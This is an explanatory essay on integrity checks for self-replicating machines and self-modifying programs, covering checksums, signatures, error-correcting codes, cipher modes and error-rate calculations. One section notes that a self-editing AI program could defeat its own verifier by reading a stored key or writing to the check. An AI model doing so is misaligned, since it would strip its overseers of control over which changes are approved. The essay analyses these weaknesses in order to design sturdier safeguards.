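# Signature checks on machines that copy or rewrite themselves: what they can and cannot guarantee

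## What a signature check on a self-copying machine is meant to do

A replicator is a machine or program that makes working copies of itself. Most designs include a description, which is a stored set of instructions that the replicator uses to build each copy and passes on so that the copy can do the same. In a signature check, a part of the machine called the verifier tests whether the description still matches an approved version before the machine builds or runs anything. If the test fails, the machine stops. The same safeguard can cover self-modification, where a machine or program changes its own code, design, learned weights or stored instructions.

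General-purpose physical replicators remain proposals. *Go Forth and Replicate*, by Moshe Sipper and James Reggia in Scientific American, explains that building them has proved so hard that most researchers study replication in simulation. Simple physical examples exist. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) includes among them mechanical parts that assembled copies of themselves in the 1950s and LEGO robots that later did so in the laboratory. Molecular replicators were still decades away when Lewis (2009) wrote about them. In software, self-copying programs date from the 1960s, worms and viruses followed, and AI agents that edit their own code now exist. As a result, many proposals for checking copies concern machines that nobody has built, and most working signature checks protect ordinary computers that never copy themselves.

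### A description used twice

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. The difficulty is that a blueprint kept inside the machine is part of the machine, so a complete blueprint would have to contain a drawing of itself, which would contain a smaller drawing, and so on without end. Sipper and Reggia compare this to an architect trying to draw a perfect plan of their own studio.

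Von Neumann solved this problem by using the description twice. The machine first interprets it as instructions and builds the offspring's body. It then copies the description without interpreting it and puts the copy into the offspring. In the architect's case, the plan covers the studio and a photocopier. Once the builders have finished both, they copy the plan on the photocopier and leave the copy in the new studio.

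In 1984 Christopher Langton devised a simulated replicator that occupies 86 cells of a cellular automaton, a grid of squares that change state by fixed local rules. A string of components circulates round a loop and encodes instructions like "go three squares ahead, then turn left". When the string reaches the loop's construction arm, the rules duplicate it. One copy keeps circulating, and the other travels down the arm and serves as instructions for building.

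Errors are heritable because the machine copies its description without interpreting it. The copier cannot detect that a line has stopped making sense, so it reproduces a mistake as faithfully as everything else. If the error occurs while the parent copies its description, the offspring's body is still sound, because the parent built it from its own intact instructions. Only the offspring's stored description is wrong, and the fault first appears in the grandchild's body. In a program there is usually no such delay, because the copied text is also the code that runs.

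Von Neumann wanted to know how machines could evolve to do more complex tasks, and his design could survive some kinds of mutation, as Freitas and Merkle recount. A designer who wants control has to prevent that evolution. Evolution by natural selection needs multiplication, heredity and variability, which means that copies are sometimes inexact. A replicator has to multiply and can hardly avoid heredity, so the designer must remove variability. Simulations suggest that variability arises easily. In 1997 Hui-Hsien Chou and Reggia scattered random components over a grid and found that small self-replicating loops appeared without anyone designing them. As the Scientific American article describes, debris from collisions then caused mutations, and the loops grew and evolved. A grid is very different from a factory, but those loops had no check of any kind to stop variants from copying themselves.

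A check on the description will not remove every heritable difference. Chris Phoenix, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, imagines a robot arm with a construction error that makes the arms it builds likely to have the same error, while the description stays correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky compares such a fault to a prion, a misfolded protein that passes on its misfolding without any change in DNA.

### Who can produce a valid value

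The verifier needs a value to test a description against. People often confuse the tools available for this, and the most useful way to distinguish them is by who could produce a value that passes.

| Tool | What it is | Who can produce a valid value |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | A short number computed from data to reveal accidental changes | Anyone |
| Cryptographic hash | A fixed-length digest for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same value | Anyone who has the data, though nobody can feasibly make altered data fit the old digest |
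| Message authentication code (MAC) | A short tag computed from the data and a secret key | Anyone who holds the secret key, which includes everyone able to check the tag |
| Digital signature | A value made with a private key, which anyone holding the matching public key can check against the data | Only the holder of the private key |
| Encryption | A transformation that makes data unreadable without a key | Anyone who holds the encrypting key; plain encryption has no built-in test of validity, and an altered text usually still decrypts to something |

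A robot that rewrites its own description can itself recompute a checksum over the new text, and the check will pass. A bare hash has the same weakness unless the reference digest is stored where the robot cannot write. So does a MAC when the robot does its own checking, because the key it uses to verify tags can also create them.

A digital signature splits the two abilities. Write d for the description and H(d) for its hash. The signer, meaning the person, body or process that holds the private key and decides what to approve, computes

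s = Sign(private key, H(d))

once, and stores s next to d. The verifier holds only the public key. It hashes whatever description it finds, call it d′, and accepts if Verify(public key, H(d′), s) comes out true. If a single character of d has changed, the hash is different and s no longer fits. Nothing inside the machine can make a new s that would.

Signatures suit replicators unusually well. A signature is data, so a parent can copy it uninterpreted along with the description, and the ten-thousandth generation can carry the same signature as the first without any machine holding the private key. The signature must be kept outside the text it signs, because it cannot cover itself. This is a small version of von Neumann's regress, and the remedy is similar, which is to keep the signature separate and copy it as data. A valid signature does not limit the number of copies, since an approved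 design stays approved however many exist.

### One copying cycle, and where a check can sit

Take a replicator that carries its own description, and follow it through one round:

1. The parent reads its description from storage.
2. The parent's verifier tests the description against the signature. This is the check before building, and if it fails, construction never begins.
3. The parent interprets the description and builds the offspring's body, including a new constructor, a new copier and a new verifier.
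4. The parent copies the description and the signature into the offspring without interpreting them.
5. A verifier, the parent's or the offspring's own, tests the copy that now sits in the offspring. This is the check before the offspring starts.
6. The offspring begins work. From here on its verifier can test its instructions again before each action, or at least before the actions that matter most, such as another round of copying.

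The check before building catches a description that has been corrupted inside the parent by wear, radiation or interference, but it cannot catch an error in the copying that comes afterwards. If a designer uses only this check, a copying error produces an offspring with a sound body and a faulty description. If the offspring's verifier works, it rejects that description when the offspring tries to reproduce, and the line ends. This may be good enough for a machine that is dangerous only in large numbers, but not for one that acts on the faulty description in the meantime.

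A check before the offspring starts closes that gap with one more pass over the data, but it does not examine the body. Reading the description can confirm that the parent had the right instructions, but not that it followed them. The parent also builds the new verifier, and if that part is missing or broken, the result is an unchecked copy whose own descendants may be unchecked as well.

Signature checks before each action are meant for machines whose instructions can change while they run. These checks slow every step. Hashing hundreds of gigabytes of learned weights before each output would be impractical, so the designer of such a program has to check parts of it, or check at chosen moments, and accept that the program could change between a check and the action it was supposed to cover.

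### Where the idea came from

People worried about runaway replicators before anyone had a plan for checking them. The physicist Freeman Dyson warned in a 1972 lecture that self-reproducing machines, used unwisely, offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster". The best-known version of this worry comes from K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about molecular nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of products by controlling individual molecules. Drexler imagined artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", in a passage quoted in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*. Freitas and Merkle credit the same book with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular replicators.

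A signature check on the blueprints addresses only part of that scenario. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, in a list that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces, names five capabilities that such a device would need to fit into one small body: mobility, a protective shell, a metabolism that breaks down random chemicals, fabrication, and control, which means a complete set of blueprints and the computers to interpret them. The check acts on control by making the blueprints useless once they differ from the approved ones.

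The Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology came out of a February 1999 workshop that the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, held with the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. Drexler and Ralph Merkle took part. Version 3.7 of the guidelines, from June 2000, says that any self-replicating device that carries the full instructions for making itself should encrypt them "such that any replication error will randomize its blueprint".

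Encryption is presumably meant to keep the machines from evolving. A small change to readable instructions may leave a machine that still works, and evolution depends on such variants. If one wrong character scrambles the entire blueprint, they never appear. Some encryption schemes have this effect, but many common ones do not.

Neighbouring rules in version 3.7 of the Guidelines call for traceability, audit trails and error-free copying of information, and they discourage mutation outside sealed laboratories. Another rule recommends encrypted instruction sets for a separate reason, to discourage piracy and irresponsible proliferation. The Guidelines thus recommend encryption both to keep instructions intact and to keep them secret. When Dyson read them, he was most interested in a third use, defence against hijacking, and he wondered whether cells had evolved something like it against viruses.

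In May 2003 the House of Representatives passed a nanotechnology bill that called for a study of safe development, whose subjects included self-replicating machines and encryption.

Two reformulations date from 2004. In version 4 of the Guidelines, the Foresight Institute required that any self-replicating machines be incapable of evolutionary change, and gave as one example of a means an encoding that any copying error would destroy. That is the better rule, because it states the required property and lets the designer choose how to achieve it. Freitas and Merkle proposed something closer to a working check, a checksum function inside the replication program that would act as an activation key. If the key were wrong, construction would halt, or the system would tag itself for disposal or destroy itself.

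Freitas and Merkle describe a checksum without naming an algorithm, and a checksum in the strict sense catches only accidental changes. A signature check on a replicator would still use the same arrangement, in which the description is tested and the machine does nothing further if the test fails. Freitas and Merkle want small changes in a design to produce machines that reliably do not work, a property they call brittleness. That is hard to guarantee by mechanical design alone, since somebody would have to show that no likely mutation leads to another viable machine. A check provides brittleness more easily, because the altered machine is never built and nobody has to work out what it would have done. They also offer a precedent in the single-celled *Tetrahymena*, which deletes up to 15% of the DNA in its somatic nucleus in each replication cycle and can remove invading genes as it does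 so. The parallel is loose, because the cell continues after removing the invading genes, whereas a failed checksum stops the machine.

By June 2004, Drexler himself was arguing, with Phoenix, that productive molecular factories need not involve autonomous self-replicating nanomachines (Foresight Institute, *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators*). Version 6 of the Guidelines reflects this change. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) still endorses the advice against designs that can survive mutation or evolve. It also still includes encryption, but its example uses a broadcast architecture, in which the machine stores no instructions and receives encrypted manufacturing instructions from outside. Such a machine has no description to corrupt or pass on, but it needs some way to tell its controller's transmissions from a stranger's, such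 as a signature or a MAC.

### Random errors, outsiders and machines that alter themselves

Jacobstein recommends redundant layers of control but concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get round most of them. Adversaries, stray radiation and machines that edit themselves are different threats, and a check that works well against one may be worthless against another.

Random copying errors arise from noise and wear and don't adapt to the check, so a good enough checksum will do. Proposals for replicators on the Moon take this approach. *To evolve or not to evolve* lists error detection and correction codes as the measure that makes its replicators unable to evolve. These codes add redundant data so that a machine can find and repair faults. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (2022) returns to the same idea.

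An outsider chooses the change and knows about the check. Such a person can easily recompute a checksum, so the design needs a signature whose private key is kept elsewhere. The outsider will then try to steal the key or disable the verifier. Jacobstein's worst case is a group that, with considerable difficulty, re-engineers a controlled system into an autonomous replicator that can spread in the natural environment. Hijacking can also happen without a human attacker. In Tierra, the ecologist Thomas Ray's simulated world of competing programs, "parasites" emerged that used other programs' copying code to reproduce.

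A machine can alter itself without malice or accident, because a program that learns or rewrites its own code changes its description as part of its normal work. Such a program is also better placed than any outsider to defeat a signature check, since it can read any secrets it stores, including a MAC key, and can write to its own verifier unless something prevents it. The lunar proposal in *To evolve or not to evolve* addresses this threat by fixing the neural weights and prohibiting learning during operation. Many builders would not accept that, since self-editing software is useful because of its edits. They need a check that allows approved changes and blocks the rest, and such a check is only as good as the signer's judgement of which changes to approve.

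Lewis objects to the emphasis on controls of this kind. Writing about replicators that would defend the world against other replicators, he argues that the behaviour of the intelligence in control is what matters, and that low-level restrictions on the copying machinery distract from it. The objection does not apply to random errors, which have no intelligence behind them. It has considerable force for a machine that alters itself, because a signature shows only that somebody approved a design, and an approved design can behave badly. Low-level controls are still useful for such a machine, because a judgement about how a program behaves holds only while the machine keeps running that program.

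## Choosing a check that catches copying errors

The designer first has to decide whether a machine should repair a description damaged by random copying errors or refuse it. An error-correcting code repairs the damage, while a checksum, hash or signature only detects it, and the machine then has to stop. Plain encryption doesn't reliably repair or detect these errors, although the Foresight Guidelines relied on it to deal with them.

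| Tool | What it catches | Who can forge it | Secret the machine must carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting code | Random errors up to a fixed number per block, which it also repairs | Anyone | None |
| Checksum | Most random errors, depending on its length | Anyone | None |
| Cryptographic hash | Random errors, and deliberate changes if nobody can replace the reference digest | Anyone who can replace the reference digest | None |
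| Digital signature | Random errors and deliberate changes, even when the signature sits next to the data | Only the holder of the private key | None, though nobody must be able to replace the public key |
| Encryption alone | Nothing reliably | Anyone who holds the key, and in some modes anyone who can flip bits | The decryption key |
| Authenticated encryption (encryption plus a MAC) | Random errors, and changes by anyone without the key | Anyone who holds the key, which includes every machine | The shared key |

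### Repairing the description

The simplest error-correcting code is repetition. The machine stores its description several times and takes, for each bit, the value that most of the copies have. Suppose each stored bit flips with probability ε, independently of the others. With r copies, r being odd, the vote goes wrong only if at least (r+1)/2 of them have flipped. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026), a paper on networks of simple artificial neurons that reproduce themselves, shows that the probability of this is at most

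(2eε)^((r+1)/2), where e ≈ 2.718.

For five copies and an ε of one in a million, the bound is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ per bit, and the exact value is nearer 10⁻¹⁷. Both figures assume that errors in different copies are independent. If a faulty reading head misreads the same position in all five copies, the vote returns the wrong bit.

The parts that take the vote can also fail. The same paper considers networks in which every unit gives the wrong output with a fixed probability. For one of its networks, redundancy is reliable while that probability stays below about 7 in 10,000. If the probability is above 1 in 512, some units become almost certain to err as the number of copies grows.

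In *To evolve or not to evolve*, Alex Ellery and A. E. Eiben use both repetition and more economical codes for their proposed lunar replicator. They suggest five copies of the description, by analogy with the five computers on the Space Shuttle, and several layers of coding. Their model for the coding is a standard for spacecraft communications that combines two codes:

- The Reed-Solomon (255,223) code takes 223 bytes of data and adds 32 check bytes. It can repair up to 16 wrong bytes in the resulting 255, however many bits are wrong within each byte, so it copes well with errors that come in bursts.
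- The convolutional (7,1/2) code adds redundancy continuously. Two bits come out for every bit that goes in, and each output depends on seven successive input bits.

The reader decodes the convolutional code first. The convolutional decoder's mistakes tend to come in bursts, which the Reed-Solomon decoder can often repair. Together the two codes make a description about 2.3 times as long. Five copies of the encoded description would take up more than 11 times the original length.

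A lunar replicator also has to manufacture its own decoder. Ellery and Eiben want to build the electronics from vacuum tubes made on the Moon, and a conventional computer made of tubes would be very large. So they look for codes that simple circuits can decode, and calculate that an analogue neural network could decode the convolutional code with 514 neurons. A cryptographic hash needs exact digital logic and would probably be harder to implement on such hardware.

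Ellery and Eiben give 10⁻⁶ as a typical bit error rate in spacecraft communications and say that space systems routinely achieve 10⁻⁹. For replicators they would like 10⁻¹⁵, so that the rate summed over a population of up to a million machines is 10⁻⁹.

The effect of these error rates depends on the length of the description. If R is the error rate per bit and L the length in bits, a copy is perfect with probability e^(−RL). For a description of a billion bits (125 megabytes), a rate of 10⁻⁶ gives about 1,000 errors per copy, and practically no copy is perfect. At 10⁻⁹ there is one error per copy on average, and 37% of copies are perfect. At 10⁻¹⁵ about one copy in a million has an error. At the 10⁻⁶ rate, a strict check without any repair would reject practically every offspring, and the population would stop reproducing. The designer therefore needs repair as well as a check, which catches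 the errors that repair misses.

### What repair leaves behind

Ellery and Eiben say that their coding might not end evolution. On one of several interpretations they consider, "we have slowed evolution rather than halted it". Errors would still arise eventually if the population exceeded its limit on generations. They call this limit a Hayflick limit, after the limit on how often a cell can divide, and propose a counter that works like the shortening ends of chromosomes.

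Ellery (2022) goes further in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, claiming that redundancy and coding can effectively halt evolutionary change. The more cautious 2019 wording is better because redundancy can lower the error rate as far as memory allows, but never to zero, and a growing population creates more chances for an error to get through.

An error-correcting code can also turn a damaged description into a valid but wrong one. The Hamming (7,4) code protects four data bits with three check bits and can correct one wrong bit. Its valid codewords differ from each other in at least three places. If two bits flip, the damaged word is one bit away from a different codeword, so the decoder changes that bit and produces a valid word with three errors. Stronger codes make such mistakes much rarer, and they usually report failure when there is too much damage to correct. But once a decoder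 has made this mistake, the code can't reveal it. If the parent then re-encodes the result for its offspring, the new check bits will match the wrong data.

A hash or signature from the original signer closes this gap, as long as every machine copies the value and never recomputes it. Checking that value shows whether the description still matches the version the signer approved, however many generations ago that was, while a code can only show that the description is well formed. A machine should repair the description first, then verify the repaired text, and only then build.

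A code that protects the description cannot correct inherited construction errors like the one in Phoenix's robot arm. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) suggests that a space probe built too inaccurately might reach its target star and then fail to reproduce. Ellery replies that error-correcting codes can raise the fidelity of replication to any level. This does not answer the objection, because the codes raise only the fidelity of the description. A designer would have to control construction errors in some other way, such as by measuring finished parts against a standard that the machines do not make themselves.

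### How many errors get past a checksum

Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that no prudent civilisation would build self-replicating space probes, since mutants might consume the galaxy. Wiley (2011) replies in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* that engineers could prevent any mutant from becoming operational, and that "a simple checksum might suffice". He estimates that exploring the galaxy takes about 100 billion replications, and notes that a human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions, often without a single cancer. Cancer is common enough that this comparison offers little reassurance, but simple arithmetic can test the claim about checksums.

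Suppose every machine builds two offspring per generation for 24 generations, and no machine dies. The population triples each time, so a single ancestor leads to

3²⁴ ≈ 2.8 × 10¹¹ machines.

Ellery uses the same assumptions and reports 424 billion machines. His formula adds up the populations of all 24 generations, so it counts each surviving machine again in each later generation.

Now suppose that one copy in 1,000 has a randomly damaged description, even after repair. That makes about 2.8 × 10⁸ damaged descriptions. A check value of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a random text fits the stored one with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The expected number of damaged descriptions that pass is 2.8 × 10⁸ divided by 2ⁿ:

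| Length of the check value | Damaged descriptions expected to pass |
|---|---|
| 16 bits | About 4,300 |
| 32 bits | About 0.07 |
| 64 bits | About 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 256 bits | About 2 × 10⁻⁶⁹ |

With a 32-bit checksum, the chance that at least one damaged description gets through in the whole expansion is roughly 6%, so Wiley's suggestion is nearly right for random errors.

The table leaves out inheritance. A damaged description that matches its checksum by chance will pass every later check too, and the machine's descendants will inherit both the description and the checksum. If such machines multiplied as fast as the others, the final population would contain about one of them on average with a 32-bit checksum. This average is misleading, because most runs would end with none, while a few in which an error went undetected early would end with a very large number. With a 256-bit checksum,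 the average is about 4 × 10⁻⁶⁸.

These figures assume that damage is random, so that a damaged description is as likely to match the checksum as a text drawn at random. Real faults can be more regular. A checksum that adds up the words of the description will miss an error that swaps two of them. A 32-bit cyclic redundancy check (CRC) catches any single burst of errors up to 32 bits long. But a memory cell stuck at zero may produce the same damaged text thousands of times, and if that text matches the checksum, all of the copies pass.

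A cryptographic hash is much safer against such patterns, because its designers try to make the output unpredictable for every kind of input. A 256-bit hash takes 28 bytes more than a 32-bit checksum, and I see no good reason to save those bytes except on very primitive hardware.

### Does encryption randomize the blueprint?

The Foresight Institute's rule of 2000 instead relies on encryption to make any replication error randomize the blueprint. Whether this works depends on how the designer applies the cipher. A block cipher such as AES scrambles a short block of text (128 bits for AES), and a mode of operation is a method for using it on longer texts. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation: Methods and Techniques* (Dworkin, 2001) defines five modes for NIST, the US standards agency. All five are for confidentiality, and two of them show how the rule can fail.

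In counter mode (CTR), the machine encrypts a running count to produce a stream of bits and combines the stream with the text. Writing ⊕ for the operation that flips a bit wherever the other input is 1, decryption is

plaintext = ciphertext ⊕ stream.

If a copying error flips one bit of the ciphertext, exactly one bit of the blueprint flips and the rest stays readable. This is the kind of small, heritable mutation that the rule was meant to prevent.

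Cipher block chaining (CBC) links each block to the one before it:

plaintext block i = Decrypt(key, ciphertext block i) ⊕ ciphertext block i−1.

An error in one ciphertext block garbles the matching plaintext block and flips one bit in the next. The garbled block is about one eight-millionth of a billion-bit description. If it falls in the plans for a minor part, the machine may still work.

Slides from a workshop on cipher modes at NIST (2023) compare the effects of a single flipped bit when there is no MAC:

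| Mode | Effect of one flipped ciphertext bit on the decrypted text |
|---|---|
| CTR, OFB | Flips the corresponding bit |
| ECB, XTS | Garbles the corresponding 128-bit block |
| CBC | Garbles one block and flips one bit |
| Methods in NIST's Special Publications 800-38F and 800-38G | Randomizes the whole text |

The methods in the last row have the property the rule requires, but NIST intended them mainly for short data such as keys and card numbers. When the Foresight Institute published its rule, the older federal standard included ECB, CBC, CFB and OFB, according to NIST's overview of modes. None of these modes would have randomized a long blueprint after a single flipped bit.

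A wide-block cipher treats the entire description as one block, so every bit of the output depends on every bit of the input. The machine then has to process the whole description before it can read the first instruction.

The cryptographer Ronald Rivest proposed another solution in 1997, the all-or-nothing transform, which needs no secret at all. Let m₁ to mₛ be the blocks of the description, and let E(K, x) mean the encryption of x with key K. Whoever prepares the description picks a random key K and computes

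cᵢ = mᵢ ⊕ E(K, i) for each block.

The next step hides K in a final block that depends on all the others. With a fixed public key K₀ (public here means only that everyone knows it),

hᵢ = E(K₀, cᵢ ⊕ i), and cₛ₊₁ = K ⊕ h₁ ⊕ h₂ ⊕ … ⊕ hₛ.

To read the description, a machine computes every hᵢ, combines them with the final block to recover K, and uses K to decrypt the description. If a single bit of any block is wrong, the machine recovers the wrong K and the whole description decrypts to noise. The transform protects only against accidental errors, because anyone can reverse it, edit the description and apply the transform again.

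Noise can still cause trouble if a constructor tries to execute it. To prevent this, the designer can end the description with a fixed pattern, such as 128 zeros, and have the machine check for it after decryption. Random text would match with probability 2⁻¹²⁸.

Authenticated encryption catches errors by attaching a tag, in effect a message authentication code (MAC), to the text. If the tag does not match, the machine discards the text. This meets the purpose of the rule without randomizing anything.

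With any of these methods, the error-correcting code has to be added after encryption, so that the machine repairs the stored text before decrypting it. Otherwise the machine would lose its entire description to one flipped bit that the code could easily have fixed.

### A single decision, or a key in every machine

A signature check produces a yes or no, carried by a single instruction or wire in the verifier. A fault there can turn a refusal into an approval, and the machine can then use the damaged blueprint because it was readable even before the check. Authenticated encryption can have the same weakness. GCM, a widely used version, encrypts in counter mode, so if a copying error flips one bit of the ciphertext, a machine that ignores the wrong tag gets a blueprint with one flipped bit.

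A wide-block cipher or an all-or-nothing transform removes this weak point for random errors. The machine gets a usable blueprint only by doing the full calculation correctly on undamaged text, so there is no yes-or-no answer for a fault to reverse. A fault in the decryption circuit will almost always produce more noise. Freitas and Merkle compare their checksum to an activation key, but in their proposal the checksum only determines whether the machine continues. Rivest's transform uses an actual key, which the machine has to compute from the entire stored text.

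The parent keeps a decrypted blueprint in working memory while it builds. An error at that stage can still cause defects in the offspring's body, but it will not enter the inherited description as long as the parent copies the stored, encrypted version.

Encryption with a secret key has another drawback in a replicator. A machine that reproduces without outside help must be able to read its description, and so must its offspring. If the parent copies the encrypted text unchanged, it must also pass on the same key. After 24 generations in the example above, there would be 280 billion copies of that key.

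Anyone who extracts the key from one machine can read the blueprint, so encryption no longer prevents piracy, which was the Guidelines' other reason for using it. With an ordinary cipher the same key also encrypts, so the thief can prepare an altered description that every machine will decrypt normally. The broadcast design that Jacobstein describes avoids part of this problem, because its machines store no description and the controller could give each one a different key.

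A designer who wants protection against both accidents and outsiders can sign the description, then apply the all-or-nothing transform to the description and signature together. The machine needs only the signer's public key, so it carries no secret. Random damage scrambles the whole description even if the verifier is broken. A working verifier rejects an outsider's edits, but an outsider who can also disable the verifier will still succeed.

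### Storing a signature beside the data it covers

If the signer writes a signature into the description it signs, the text and its hash change, so the signature no longer matches. Signing the new text produces a different signature, and inserting that one changes the text again. The signer would need a text that already contained its own correct signature. Even finding a text that contains its own 256-bit hash would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. A 32-bit checksum is weak enough that people can construct files that contain their own checksum.

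The usual solution is to store the signature in a separate file, or in a reserved field that the verifier leaves out when it computes the hash. The public key does not cause this problem, because it exists before the signer signs anything. So the description can include both the public key and the plans for the verifier, and the signature covers them.

Software developers face a related problem when they want outsiders to confirm that a published program was built from its source code. An outsider can rebuild the program and compare the two versions byte for byte, but cannot recreate a signature inside it without the private key. *Embedded signatures*, a guide from the Reproducible Builds project, describes several solutions. The developers can build the program, sign it, save the signature in a separate file, and include that file in the released source code. Later builds then copy the signature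 into the right place, as a replicator would copy its signature into each offspring. A tool can also ignore the signature during the comparison or strip it out beforehand.

Reproducible Builds warns that a tool that ignores signatures must be easy to audit, since it might also ignore bytes that change how the program behaves. In a replicator, likewise, any region that the verifier skips can change from one generation to the next without failing the check. The designer should give each skipped region a fixed position and length and ensure that the constructor never reads it as instructions.

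Data that differs between machines, such as serial numbers and the generation counter that Ellery and Eiben propose, has to stay outside the signature. If the signature covered the counter, the first offspring would fail the check as soon as its parent updated the count. Storing several copies of the counter and voting among them can protect it against noise, but won't stop anyone who can write to that memory from resetting it to zero.

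## Keeping the check working through many generations

Even if no machine ever accepts a description that differs from the approved one, the population can drift from its design. Machines can pass on differences that are not in the description, and a parent will occasionally build an offspring whose verifier does not work. Replicators are meant to produce many offspring, and both problems grow with the number of births.

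### Differences that never enter the description

Suppose that the construction error in Phoenix's robot arm is a slight bend. How much it matters depends on how much of it carries over to the next arm. Let x be an arm's deviation from the design. The arm that it builds deviates by

x′ = ax + e,

where a is the share of the old error that carries over and e is a fresh random error. If a is one half, less than 0.1% of the original bend remains after ten births. If a is 1, nothing fades and the fresh errors add up. If a is greater than 1, every bend gets worse until the arms stop working.

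In the expansion from the previous section, every machine builds two offspring per generation for 24 generations. Two thirds of the machines in each generation are new, so a line of descent contains 16 births on average. When a is 1, the typical deviation at the end is four times that of a single birth, because the typical sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number.

Freitas and Merkle report Luksha's classification, which fits these cases. In "near replication of an ancestor", every machine stays close to the original. In "near replication of a parent", each machine resembles the one that built it, but the line can drift any distance from the original. A signature check makes the description an exact replica but does not lower *a*. To lower *a*, the designer needs the outside measuring standard mentioned earlier.

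Yudkowsky's "prion" is a defect that does not fade from one generation to the next. In his example, a flawed lever arm still works but reliably produces the same flaw in any lever arm made with its help. He suggests that designers audit a replicator against the mutations most likely to occur. For prions, this would mean testing, for each likely manufacturing defect, whether an arm with that defect reproduces it in the arms it helps make.

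The audit is harder for a machine that tolerates faults well. Yudkowsky warns, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, that "error tolerance is the root of all evolvability". If a controller compensates for a bent arm, the machine keeps building and the defect remains in the population. In a less tolerant machine, the arm would jam and the defect would spread no further. A reasonable compromise is to let the controller compensate up to a fixed limit and halt construction beyond it.

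Inheritance of this kind becomes the rule when a machine copies itself by inspection. Laing showed that a replicator does not need a stored description. In one version, which Freitas and Merkle describe step by step, the machine builds an analyser that moves over it and identifies the type and position of every part. The machine turns the results into a description and destroys the analyser. A constructor builds the offspring from the description, and the machine then destroys the description too. Suthakorn and Chirikjian did something similar in hardware, with a LEGO-based transistor circuit whose layout supplied the assembly commands for its replica.

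A machine that copies itself by inspecting its own structure passes on any changes the inspection records. Peter Silcox warns that a random change could disable the subsystem that prevents evolution, and every later machine in that line would then lack it.

A signature can still help here, provided the parts are discrete. The machine would carry only the signature, inspect itself to produce a parts list, and check the list against the signature before building from it. This works if any two sound machines produce exactly the same list, which they never will if the list includes measurements. Friedman, whom Freitas and Merkle also quote, thinks self-inspection might be practical where a sensor can read a part number off each subassembly. He can't see how sensors would reach the inside of a molecular machine with moles of parts (a mole is about 6 × 10²³).

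### When a parent builds a broken verifier

A machine whose verifier refuses everything cannot reproduce, so it does not pass on the fault. If the verifier instead accepts everything, the machine is left unchecked. If this second fault arises in one of every billion new machines, about 280 of the 2.8 × 10¹¹ machines at the end of the expansion will be unchecked.

Those 280 machines are not dangerous yet. Each still has the correct description, which includes the plans for a working verifier, so its offspring will normally have one. Harm requires a second error, in which an unchecked machine damages the description as it copies it. The previous section assumed that this happens to one copy in 1,000, even after repair. By the end of the expansion the average machine has built one offspring, since every machine except the ancestor is the offspring of another. The expected number of damaged descriptions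 that unchecked parents pass on is therefore

280 × 1 × 1/1,000 ≈ 0.3.

If the offspring also tests its description before it starts work, the damage gets through only when the offspring's verifier is broken too, and the expected number falls to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. This test helps less if the damage occurs earlier, in the parent's stored description, because the parent then builds the offspring from faulty instructions and the offspring's verifier may be faulty as well.

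The numbers are much worse if offspring inherit the broken verifier. This could happen in several ways:

- The parent tests each new verifier by comparing it with its own.
- The machines copy themselves by inspection.
- The copying error in an unchecked machine falls on the plans for the verifier.

A machine is then unchecked if the fault occurred at any of the births in its line of descent, of which there are 16 on average:

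2.8 × 10¹¹ × 16 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 4,500.

Individual outcomes vary widely around this average. A fault in an early generation is very unlikely but would affect a large part of the final population. A typical expansion would end with somewhat more than 1,000 unchecked machines.

Whole lines of machines would now copy their descriptions without any check. An average line of descent contains about 123 pairs of births in which the verifier could break at the earlier one and the description at the later one. The expected number of machines with both faults is

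2.8 × 10¹¹ × 123 × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻³ ≈ 35,

if damaged machines multiply as fast as sound ones. Most would not, because random damage usually produces a machine that doesn't work.

The rate of one in a billion is hard to establish. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher, a manufacturer would have to test about 3 billion verifiers and find none that accepts everything.

Designers might instead fit three locks, each with the same fault rate of one in a billion and each able to stop construction on its own. A copy is then unchecked only if all three locks are broken. The table gives the expected number of unchecked machines at the end of the expansion.

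| Arrangement | Offspring do not inherit the fault | Offspring inherit the fault |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 280 | 4,500 |
| Three locks with independent faults | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹² |
| Three locks, where one fault in 1,000 disables all of them | 0.3 | 4.5 |

If the faults are independent, the two extra locks reduce the number of unchecked machines by a factor of 10¹⁸ when offspring do not inherit the fault. If one fault in 1,000 is common to all three locks, the factor falls to 1,000.

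A replicator's three locks are unlikely to fail independently, because the same parent builds them all with the same arm, from the same description, and probably from the same batch of material. Three copies of one circuit also share any mistake in its design. Locks that work on different principles are closer to independent, such as an electronic signature check and a part that the machine cannot make. Even then, the estimate covers only accidental failures, since a parent that deliberately builds bad locks can break all three at once.

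### Would such machines evolve?

A few hundred faulty machines among 280 billion might not matter much if natural selection had little to work on. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argued that it would have very little. He was answering the view that limited resources and competing replicators are enough to guarantee evolution. What matters, he replied, is how much selection there is, and Price's equation gives the amount:

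change in the average of a trait = Cov(relative fitness, trait).

A machine's relative fitness is its number of offspring divided by the population average. Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. It is small whenever either quantity hardly varies, even if the two are perfectly correlated.

Yudkowsky applied this to nanodevices with encrypted instructions, as the Foresight Institute had proposed. Every device would be a precise molecular copy, and assembly mistakes would not be heritable, because the offspring receives a digital copy of the original instructions. Prions would be the remaining way for a change to be inherited. He imagines a device that copies itself every 1,000 seconds and a beneficial prion that saves one carbon atom, which cuts the time to 999.99999 seconds. The advantage is one part in 100 million, so the prion's lineage would need about 100 million generations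 to double in number relative to the others.

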